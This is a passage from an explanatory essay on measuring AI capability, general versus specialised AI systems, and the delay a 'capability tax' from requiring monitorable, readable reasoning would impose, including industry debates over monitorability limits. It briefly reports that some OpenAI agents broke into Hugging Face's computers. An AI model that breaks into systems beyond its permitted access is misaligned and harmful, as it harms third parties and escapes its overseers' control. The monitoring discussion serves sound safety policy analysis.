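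Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities, drawn from research on people, beneath the general one. That model gave impossible results, including negative variances, so they had to replace it with one that had a single narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Machines' abilities may therefore not divide up the way people's do.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models that had only been pretrained. One component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation in their scores, and three captured about 97 per cent.

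Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers newer models and a wider range of tests, including video, computer-aided design and games, found a smaller general component that captured about half of the variation. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at working through long tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the essay calls this component "Claudiness". Many models had not taken every test, and Epoch filled the gaps using scores from similar models, which may have made the general component look larger than it is.

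Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, again found one dominant dimension. The study used a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 complete sets of scores on 12 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), four of which imitate paid professional work or jobs with many steps. One component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores, and the four work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor under a rule Zhu had set in advance.

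Zhu then left out each work benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. The three factors lost their advantage when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall. So one number captures most, but probably not quite all, of what the benchmarks measure.

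### One scale for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that a model with capability C, taking a benchmark with difficulty D, will get the score

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope, a, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50 per cent. A model at 2.5 should score about 82 per cent, and one at 1.5 about 18 per cent.

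A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch has since added more benchmarks, including seven that *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July. Researchers can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. This lets them compare models released years apart, even when the older tests have become too easy to distinguish between the newer models.

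The units are arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI capability, argues that the size of the intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. If so, a ten-point gap between models at the bottom of the scale may not reflect as large a difference in capability as a ten-point gap at the top.

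The equation allows each model only one capability, so the single scale is an assumption rather than a finding. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, and say they chose it for simplicity. The resulting index works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores. It also tracked the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person, more closely than most single benchmarks did.

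Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on images. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity.

The good fit shows that one number usefully summarizes how these models score on these tests. But that number may not measure a single ability, because scores produced by Thomson's 10,000 small abilities could fit the equation just as well.

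### What training compute can explain

AI test scores could correlate across subjects because language models differ enormously in training compute, and more compute usually improves performance in every subject. Age has a similar effect among primary school pupils. Those with bigger feet tend to spell better because they are older and have had more lessons. Most of this correlation disappears if you compare only children of the same age.

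Compute could produce a large first component even if the tests had nothing else in common. Suppose each of 12 tests has a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of training compute, and the tests are otherwise unrelated. Any two of them will have a correlation of 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. When all the correlations between K tests equal r, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K = (1 + 11 × 0.72) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.74

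Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of similar models, the logarithm of training compute accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the general component of test scores.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he allowed for each model's number of parameters, and he concluded that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. But 0.48 is still about as strong as the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. His dominant factor had explained 72 per cent of the shared variation. It also broke into two large ones (41 and 37 per cent) when he put the scores on a different mathematical scale without allowing for size, so size can't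 be the whole reason it broke up.

The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.5 times as much compute as training one of the same size on 2 trillion. Some of the correlation that Kearns attributes to other causes may therefore come from compute.

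Companies rarely publish the size of their best models now, so other researchers have controlled for release date instead. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations between scores. In Krakauer's data on 19 models and five benchmarks, removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90 to 77 per cent. In Zhu's data, it reduced the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the margin of error is wide enough to include no reduction.

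A strong general factor remained in both studies, but release date is a crude substitute for compute because a company may release a small model and a huge one on the same day. Zhu could find compute figures for only 58 models. In that group, controlling for both compute and date did not shrink the general factor further than controlling for date alone.

A better study would compare many models trained with the same amount of compute but with different data, designs and training methods. If the models that did well in mathematics still did well in law, something other than compute must be improving both, such as cleaner data or a better learning method. If the correlation between mathematics and law scores disappeared, the general factor would mostly reflect how much compute companies had used. If it became negative, improving a model in one subject would probably make it worse in the other.

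Even that study couldn't fully settle the question. Extra compute may improve scores in every subject by increasing one general ability, just as age improves a child's spelling partly by improving memory. Holding compute constant would then remove much of the difference in ability that researchers wanted to measure. To test this, they would have to use extra compute on one subject and see whether scores rose in the others.

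### Uneven abilities

A strong general factor doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores models in ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Each domain is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a well-educated adult's level in all ten would give 100 per cent:

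| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 in seven domains and worse in none, as you would expect if models improve across the board. But it scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. The scores are out of date, because companies have released much stronger models since GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, still uses Hendrycks and colleagues' scores.

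The totals depend on what people choose to count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although the theory of human abilities is independent of AI, the people applying it to machines choose the tests and the weights. Counting long-term storage twice, for example, would lower GPT-5's total from 57 to about 52 per cent.

Factor analysis can miss this unevenness because it uses only the differences between models. If every model scores zero for storing long-term memories, scores on that test don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tests. One factor could then explain 90 per cent of the differences between models without revealing a serious weakness that they all share. The Epoch index has the same limitation, since it just assigns a high difficulty to a benchmark that every model fails.

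### Prediction and cause

Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on every task, so improving that ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

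The essay treats Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming, but this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Stronger evidence, according to the essay, is that developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if skills transferred easily. But they may be buying that data to speed up improvements that would have come anyway.

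Correlated scores are useful for prediction whether or not one general ability explains them. Ruan and colleagues used simpler tests and data from weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks. Researchers can predict one score from another without knowing why the two rise together, as long as developers keep training models in much the same way.

The predictions are less reliable when training changes. In Burnell and colleagues' data, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. If a company put nearly all its training effort into mathematics, its model might do much worse in law than the old correlations suggested. A higher index is good evidence that a new model will do better on an ordinary programming test, but weak evidence that it can retain new information for a month.

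## How general AI systems compare with specialised ones

A company that needs an AI to prove theorems or forecast rain can build a specialised system or use a general model. Studies of correlations between test scores don't show which to choose, because nearly all the models they covered were general ones. Direct comparisons are more useful, but "specialised" has at least three meanings, and which system performs better can depend on which meaning is used.

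### What counts as specialised

Some systems, such as the protein model AlphaFold, are built for one task from the start. Developers can also tune a general model by training it further on one subject. Or they can leave the model unchanged and give it tools or a procedure for the domain, such as a proof checker or a program that chooses which of its answers to submit.

In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, present this as a success for a broad model working in ordinary language. They also say that Google DeepMind trained it further on theorem-proving and gave it a collection of good solutions and some tips on IMO problems. This version looks more general than a purpose-built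 theorem prover but more specialised than the ordinary Gemini, so its result is evidence for general systems only if this kind of tuning doesn't count as specialising.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the best-known case of a general model overtaking a specialised one. The test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which school students attempt six hard programming problems for up to 600 points and may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

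OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its general reasoning model o1, in a programming contest. The model had extra reinforcement learning on programming and was used with an elaborate hand-built procedure. The procedure split each problem into its scored subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then ran the programs on invented test inputs, grouped those that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs, starting with the hardest subtasks. The system scored 213 points, which placed it roughly in the middle of the human contestants.

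OpenAI later gave the same problems to a newer model, o3, without this procedure. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 it had used the most computation to write. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When it couldn't easily verify a program, it often wrote a second one that was slow but simple, then compared their outputs.

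But o3 also had far more training compute than o1, and more recent data. Fifty randomly chosen submissions would have earned o1-ioi an average of 156 points, so the hand-built procedure added 57. o3 with its simple rule scored about 240 points more than that random choice. OpenAI doesn't report how o3 scored with the hand-built procedure, so we can't tell whether specialisation had stopped helping.

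General models did even better in 2025. At that year's IOI, an OpenAI system came sixth in a comparison with 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*. OpenAI used a group of general reasoning models and trained none of them specially for the contest. A month later, OpenAI entered the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models solved all 12 problems without a special procedure, 11 of them at the first attempt. The best human team solved 11 of the 12.

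Researchers still used hand-built procedures, however. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), much of the same team at the chip company NVIDIA, combined a procedure with tuning. They tuned a small model, Nano, and a large one, Ultra, on solutions to 22,000 contest problems. The table shows the percentage of points each model earns, or problems it solves, with one answer per problem. "CC" marks the tuned versions, and LiveCodeBench Pro is another set of contest problems.

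| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano-CC | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra-CC | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Nano uses 3 billion parameters for each token and Ultra uses 55 billion, so tuning brought Nano roughly level with a model that needs 18 times as much computation per token. But GLM-5.2, a general model, beat both tuned models on all three tests. Much of the tuned models' skill also came from another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which generated the solutions they were trained on. Training on those solutions raised Nano's IOI score from 21.7 to 46.7 per cent, while reinforcement learning without them raised it only to 24.9 per cent.

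Ficek and colleagues then added a procedure called GenCorrect. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and GenCorrect submits ten that differ as much as possible. It then gives the model their scores, and the model writes a new batch. This repeats until the model has used its 50 submissions. At the 2025 IOI, GenCorrect would have raised Ultra-CC's score from 304 points to 502, above the gold threshold of 438.3. A version prepared for the 2026 contest scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27. The IOI didn't supervise that run, though the team says the model kept to the human contestants' time limits and had no internet access.

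Specialised methods were still useful after the 2024 result. A better general model had made one hand-built procedure unnecessary, but two years later another added almost 200 points to a newer model. A stronger general model with the second procedure might do better still.

### From Lean to plain English

At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved three others, including the contest's hardest, but took two to three days on each. Neither system solved the two problems in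 combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

A year later, Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in English, scoring 35 points within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours per session. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had also solved five of the six problems, without tools. In a statement that Willison reproduces, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer thinking rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology".

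The rise from 28 to 35 is smaller than it looks because the gold threshold also rose, from 29 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. The systems went from one point below the threshold to exactly on it. They improved more in speed and in no longer needing a translator, but the gain in speed is hard to interpret because a model that works for four hours on thousands of chips may use more computation than one that works for three days on a few. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof's main training took the equivalent of one Google AI chip running for about 80,000 days. Neither Google nor OpenAI gave comparable figures for its 2025 model. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a member of OpenAI's team says only that they extended the model's thinking time to hours.

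Specialised systems had also improved. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, reported that its system Aristotle also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs in Lean. The best formal system therefore tied with the best natural-language systems on that year's problems.

By 2026 the maths Olympiad had become too easy to show whether general or specialised systems were better at it. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports a perfect score for a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian news report, says that a Huawei system also got all 42 points under official grading. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. An investor reported perfect scores for four more systems, including general models from OpenAI and Anthropic and a system from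 Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. But he used AI agents to grade those answers, which is much weaker evidence than official grading.

### Proteins and weather

Specialised systems still lead in some sciences. In the 2024 round of CASP, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures, most of the leading entries relied on AlphaFold 2 or its successor, AlphaFold 3. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own neural network, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model. The centre said AIFS was up to 20 per cent better on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

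These were victories over physics simulations and other specialised programs, because researchers rarely enter a general language model in such comparisons. They don't show how well one would do if a company spent a billion dollars training it on the same data. But there are good reasons to think that text is a poor medium for the job. A global forecast may cover a million points on the Earth's surface, with 80 quantities at each, such as temperature and wind speed at various heights. A language model that wrote 100 of those numbers a second would need

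80,000,000 ÷ 100 = 800,000 seconds

or more than nine days, to write out tomorrow's weather. A specialised network produces all 80 million numbers at once.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that as computing power grows, developers will need less knowledge of a domain, such as proteins, to build a good model for it, but the model will still gain from working only on that domain. AlphaFold's history partly supports this. Version 3 did without some of the geometry that its designers had built into version 2, but it also became less specialised, since it predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and possible drugs.

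Weather forecasting offers a similar example in Microsoft's Aurora, a model described in *Nature* in 2025 and trained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. Its developers then tuned copies of it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms, and these beat the established forecasts on most measures. Good records of air pollution go back only a couple of decades, so it helps to start from a model already trained to predict how air moves. Broad training helped here, but it was all within one science, and nothing suggests that adding unrelated text would improve Aurora's forecasts.

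### Who gets the credit in a hybrid

Many systems in these comparisons combine a general model with specialised parts. AlphaProof is one example, although it is usually called specialised. Its core is a language model with 3 billion parameters, first trained on about 300 billion tokens of mathematical text and code. The model suggests next steps in a proof, a search explores the promising ones, and the proof checker Lean rejects any invalid step.

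The general model Gemini helped in two further ways. AlphaProof had far too few formal problems to train on, so Google DeepMind tuned a version of Gemini to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal ones. Even bad translations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. During the contest, an ordinary version of Gemini proposed hundreds of possible answers to the problems that required an answer as well as a proof. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones and tried to prove the rest.

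It is difficult to divide the credit for this. Removing a part and measuring how far the score falls gives misleading results when the parts depend on each other. Suppose a language model and a proof checker solve 40 per cent of a set of problems together, and either one alone solves 5 per cent. Removing either lowers the score by 35 points, so the credit given to the two parts adds up to 70 points, more than the 40 the whole system scored.

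AlphaProof solved more past IMO problems, excluding geometry, when it was given more computation. It solved 33.2 per cent with two minutes of search per problem on one chip, and 43.7 per cent with 12 hours, or 360 times as much computation. For the hardest problems, it could also generate simpler or more general variants and train on those before trying the original again. This raised the figure to 58.3 per cent, using an average of 500 chip-days per problem. Prior training mattered more than these figures suggest, though. Hubert and colleagues found that the fully trained system solved about 30 per cent of the problems with very little search, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search.

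A filter that any competent programmer could write improved OpenAI's programming system more than twice as much as extra training on programming did. The general model o1 had a rating of 1673 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The extra training raised it to 1807. The filter, which discarded every program that failed the sample tests supplied with each problem, raised it to 2092, and the rest of the hand-built procedure raised it to 2214.

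The IOI result supports the same conclusion. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit all 10,000 of its programs for each problem, its score rose from 213 to 362.14, just enough for a gold medal. The model had already written programs that good but couldn't identify them. A reliable checker helps most in that situation, but it doesn't help if none of the candidates is right.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, depends on this kind of checking. Gemini suggests changes to a computer program, a separate evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and Gemini then tries to improve the best ones. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. AlphaTensor, an earlier system trained only to search for multiplication methods, hadn't matched that result for ordinary or complex numbers. The general model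 did better than the specialist only because the evaluator could check exactly whether each method worked and count its multiplications, and few hospitals or law firms have a comparable way to check results.

### What makes a specialist worth building

Cost is often a better reason than performance to prefer a general model. If a broad model costs $1 billion to develop and 200 industries split the cost equally, each pays $5 million. An industry would need a good reason to spend $50 million, ten times as much, on a model of its own. This is also why the companies with the most money tend to build broad models, which they can sell to everyone.

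Running costs favour the specialist. Suppose a large general model costs 1.8 cents per answer and a small tuned one 0.1 cents, which is about the ratio of computation between Ultra and Nano. If tuning the small model costs $1 million and the two do the job equally well, the company recovers its money after

$1,000,000 ÷ $0.017 ≈ 59 million answers

A bank that checks millions of payments a day would reach that point within weeks, while a law firm with a few thousand questions a month never would.

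The number of good training examples in a field also matters. When there are few, a model can compensate only with what it learned elsewhere, which favours starting from a broad model. When a field has plenty of data that isn't text, such as decades of weather measurements, a broad language model has much less to contribute. In mathematics, the supply of usable examples grew as models improved. Google DeepMind chose the formal language Lean in 2024 because computers can check Lean proofs with certainty, although far more mathematics exists in ordinary language. A year later, its natural-language model was reliable enough to use that larger supply directly.

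Many general models also contain specialised parts. Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only a tenth of them for any one token, because it sends each token to the parts best suited to it. Goldfeder and colleagues take this design as an admission that specialisation works. But the model learns how to divide the work during training, and the parts needn't correspond to subjects like law or chemistry. The parts are also trained together on the same data, so improvement in one subject can still carry over to another.

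### Breadth or budget

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half its training text was financial. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4 did better at most of the financial tasks they tried, without any special training in finance. Outside estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 100 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as Bloomberg used for its model, so the result doesn't prove that general models beat specialised ones, though people often cite it as proof.

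A simple model shows how little this proves about breadth. Suppose a system trains with compute C and spends a share f of it on the subject we care about. Suppose also that training on everything else helps with that subject, but only a fraction t as much. Its effective training in the subject is then

E = C × (f + t × (1 − f))

If BloombergGPT has C = 1 and f = 0.5, and t is zero, then its effective training, E, is 0.5. GPT-4, with C = 100, reaches the same figure if 0.5 per cent of its training was about finance. It could therefore have outperformed BloombergGPT even if its training on other subjects didn't help. If t is 0.1, E is about 10.5 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for BloombergGPT, so the broader training would have widened the gap. We can't tell from the result alone which of these happened.

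The other wins for general systems have the same problem. OpenAI gave o3 far more training than o1-ioi, and nobody outside Google knows how Gemini's budget compared with AlphaProof's. The evidence that skills transfer is stronger for closely related subjects. According to The Decoder, the strongest model in OpenAI's 2025 IOI entry was the one that had just reached gold-medal standard in mathematics. But programming contests and mathematical olympiads both reward long chains of exact reasoning, so we can infer little from this about whether training in mathematics makes a model better at legal work.

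Concentrating on one subject always helped when researchers held the starting model fixed, as Ficek and colleagues did. On the IOI, it raised the weaker model's score by 26.8 percentage points and the stronger model's by 5.2, although the stronger model also got less tuning. These cases support starting with a broad model when the work is mostly text, then specialising it as far as the budget allows. They don't show that a broad model would beat a narrow one trained with the same compute. Testing that would require training one model on mathematics alone and another on everything, with equal compute, and giving both the same problems.

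If Pachocki is right that OpenAI could do better at research mathematics by concentrating on it, the company's current results in the field understate what it could achieve with the same budget. He also says that important new algorithms tend to come from people with access to a lot of compute, so a rich company that builds broad models will probably find many of the ideas that a specialist would need. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on his essay, blames competition for OpenAI's decision to put automating AI research first, and favours putting the effort into mathematics or medicine instead. A company that spent as much as OpenAI on mathematics alone might well build a system that is better at mathematics, but it could sell that system only to mathematicians.

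## How much delay a capability tax would cause

A developer that loses performance by requiring readable reasoning can usually recover it by waiting, because better methods and cheaper chips keep lowering the cost of a given level of capability. The longer the wait, the more the requirement should change a forecast. The wait depends on the size of the tax, how fast costs are falling and, above all, whether the tax grows.

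### A tax that stays the same

Suppose a constraint multiplies the cost of every level of capability by k, and that cost-effectiveness improves g times a year. After t years, a given level costs g^t times less than it did. The constrained developer reaches the level it would otherwise have had at the start when g^t = k, so

delay = ln(k) ÷ ln(g) years

If the constraint doubles the cost, the delay is about 5 months at g = 5 and under 4 months at g = 10. Even if it multiplies the cost by ten, the delay is only about 17 months at g = 5.

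When k is 2, the delay is the time that costs take to halve. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8. *SMELT* implies that doing without loops takes 7 to 22 per cent more training compute, which at that rate would cause a delay of between three weeks and a little over two months.

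The compute used to train leading models has also been growing, by four to five times a year according to Epoch. Together with better algorithms, that makes g about 13 and cuts the delay from a doubling to just over 3 months. This higher value of g is the right one for estimating when a constrained model will arrive as long as budgets keep growing, but the lower value is better for a developer that can't get more chips.

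The cost of running a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. Epoch found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. At those rates, doubling the running cost would cause a delay of one to four months. But customers willing to pay more needn't wait. If readable reasoning takes twice as many tokens, a hospital can pay 20 cents for an answer instead of 10 and have it the same day. The tax causes delay mainly where the higher price would keep people from using the model, or where chips are scarce. For example, a company with a fixed number of chips for running AI researchers could run only half as many researchers.

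The same calculation works with test scores. If a constraint lowers a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 5 points, and the best models gain 15 points a year, the delay is 5 ÷ 15 of a year, or 4 months. Five points is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The 5-point drop is only an illustration, since the experiments on readable reasoning used other tests.

### A tax that grows

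If the tax grows by a factor of h each year, the constrained developer's cost-effectiveness improves by a factor of only g/h each year. The table compares two taxes at g = 5. One always doubles the cost. The other multiplies it by 1.1 at first, but this multiplier grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, reaching 1.65 after one year and about 2.5 after two.

| When an unconstrained developer would reach a milestone | Delay from the constant tax | Delay from the growing tax |
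|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 5 months | 5 months |
| In 3 years | 5 months | 13 months |
| In 5 years | 5 months | 21 months |
| In 10 years | 5 months | 41 months |

If h ever reached g, the constrained developer would stop improving altogether.

The growing tax looks much smaller at first, so a small tax today doesn't settle the argument. DeepSeek's experiment with its language reward, for example, measured the tax for one small model at one time, so it gives some idea of k but none of h. To estimate h, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on successive generations of models.

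They would also have to measure the cost multiplier very precisely. Suppose they find a multiplier of 1.1 for one generation and 1.3 for the next, a year later. Their best estimate of h is 1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18. But if each measurement could be wrong by 10 per cent, h could be anywhere from 0.97 to 1.44. The tax might be shrinking slightly or adding almost three months of delay every year.

The capability tax may grow over time. draganover argues that better pretraining lets models do more without writing. If so, a rule that a model must write down all its important reasoning would forbid more useful silent work with each generation. Pachocki adds that AI agents increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which developers have to supervise. This may make it harder to keep the reasoning free from pressure to look good, and OpenAI has relied on that freedom to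 keep the reasoning honest.

The tax could also shrink. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal numbers, and if these worked well, developers could require less of the written text. On balance the evidence favours a growing tax, but it is indirect. It shows that models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which doesn't establish that they would lose more by writing it out.

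### One developer or all of them

Suppose the leading AI company accepts a constraint that sets it back 5 months, while its closest rival is 3 months behind and refuses. The most advanced AI in the world then arrives only 3 months later than it would have, because the rival gets there first, and the careful company ends up 2 months behind. In general,

delay to the frontier = the smaller of the company's own delay and its lead

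A company with no lead can't delay the frontier by constraining itself. If every developer accepts the same constraint, it delays the frontier by the full 5 months and nobody loses their place. If the tax grows over time, being the first to accept the constraint is even harder, because the careful company falls further behind every year.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, called on OpenAI "and other frontier companies" to allow no further loss of monitorability. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to preserve it. The three deny leaking the news about Astra's design and say the article that reported it undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

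OpenAI disputed much of the letter in its reply, but agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. This is less than the letter asked for, because a company can support an industry-wide rule without changing its own practices until one exists.

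Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI would hold off on further scaling on its own if necessary. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But he also says that OpenAI is working towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of its own development, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep its own slowdowns short.

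Pachocki's best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them to protect computer systems and other infrastructure from dangerous AI. This makes a capability tax look harmful if it slows careful developers but not careless ones. It is a weaker objection to a tax on everyone, since attackers' models would then improve more slowly too. Pachocki wants governments to require shared safety standards, with auditors, public agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

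Some companies may be willing to accept part of a capability tax even if others don't. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't. Neither measures these sacrifices in months, so we can't tell from their accounts how large a tax Anthropic would accept.

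### Limits instead of taxes

In November, developers began to discuss a constraint that the delay formulas don't describe. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's perplexity figures and proposes that all developers stop at agreed limits until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The limits would be based on how well their models predict text and on other measures.

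OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and computer security below 0.8, and that Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. A model that always gave the right token a 37 per cent chance would score 0.99. A 40 per cent chance would give 0.91, and about 50 per cent would give 0.7. So going from the first ChatGPT to models that don't exist yet would raise this chance by about 13 percentage points.

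A limit of this kind has no multiplier k. If developers would reach the limit in June 2027 and the monitoring milestone that December, the delay would be six months, however inefficient readable reasoning is. If they reached the milestone first, the limit wouldn't delay them at all. The best way to shorten the delay would be more research on monitoring, and nobody can say with much confidence how long that will take.

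No one has agreed to such a limit either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), a Brazilian news report, explains that OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of the company's own code, so other companies can't directly compare their scores with OpenAI's.

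Anthropic answered on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He considers the score an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. For example, it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached the limit could stop improving its pretraining, put the compute into reinforcement learning, and still produce a more capable model.

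OpenAI has already seen compute move in this way. In July, some of its AI agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI tightened its controls. On 7 August it added restrictions that applied only to Astra, because the model might be skilled at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. It follows that Astra-class models had been using only about a quarter of the total.

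Experiments on older models can still produce ideas for the next one, so a rule that covers only a company's best model may delay progress by less than it seems to. A rule that covers only products on sale could delay it even less. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that people inside leading companies have discussed keeping their most advanced models for internal use. If they did, the public would wait longer for those models, but the companies' own research could keep speeding up.

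### What uneven ability does to the pace

If AI makes a share p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

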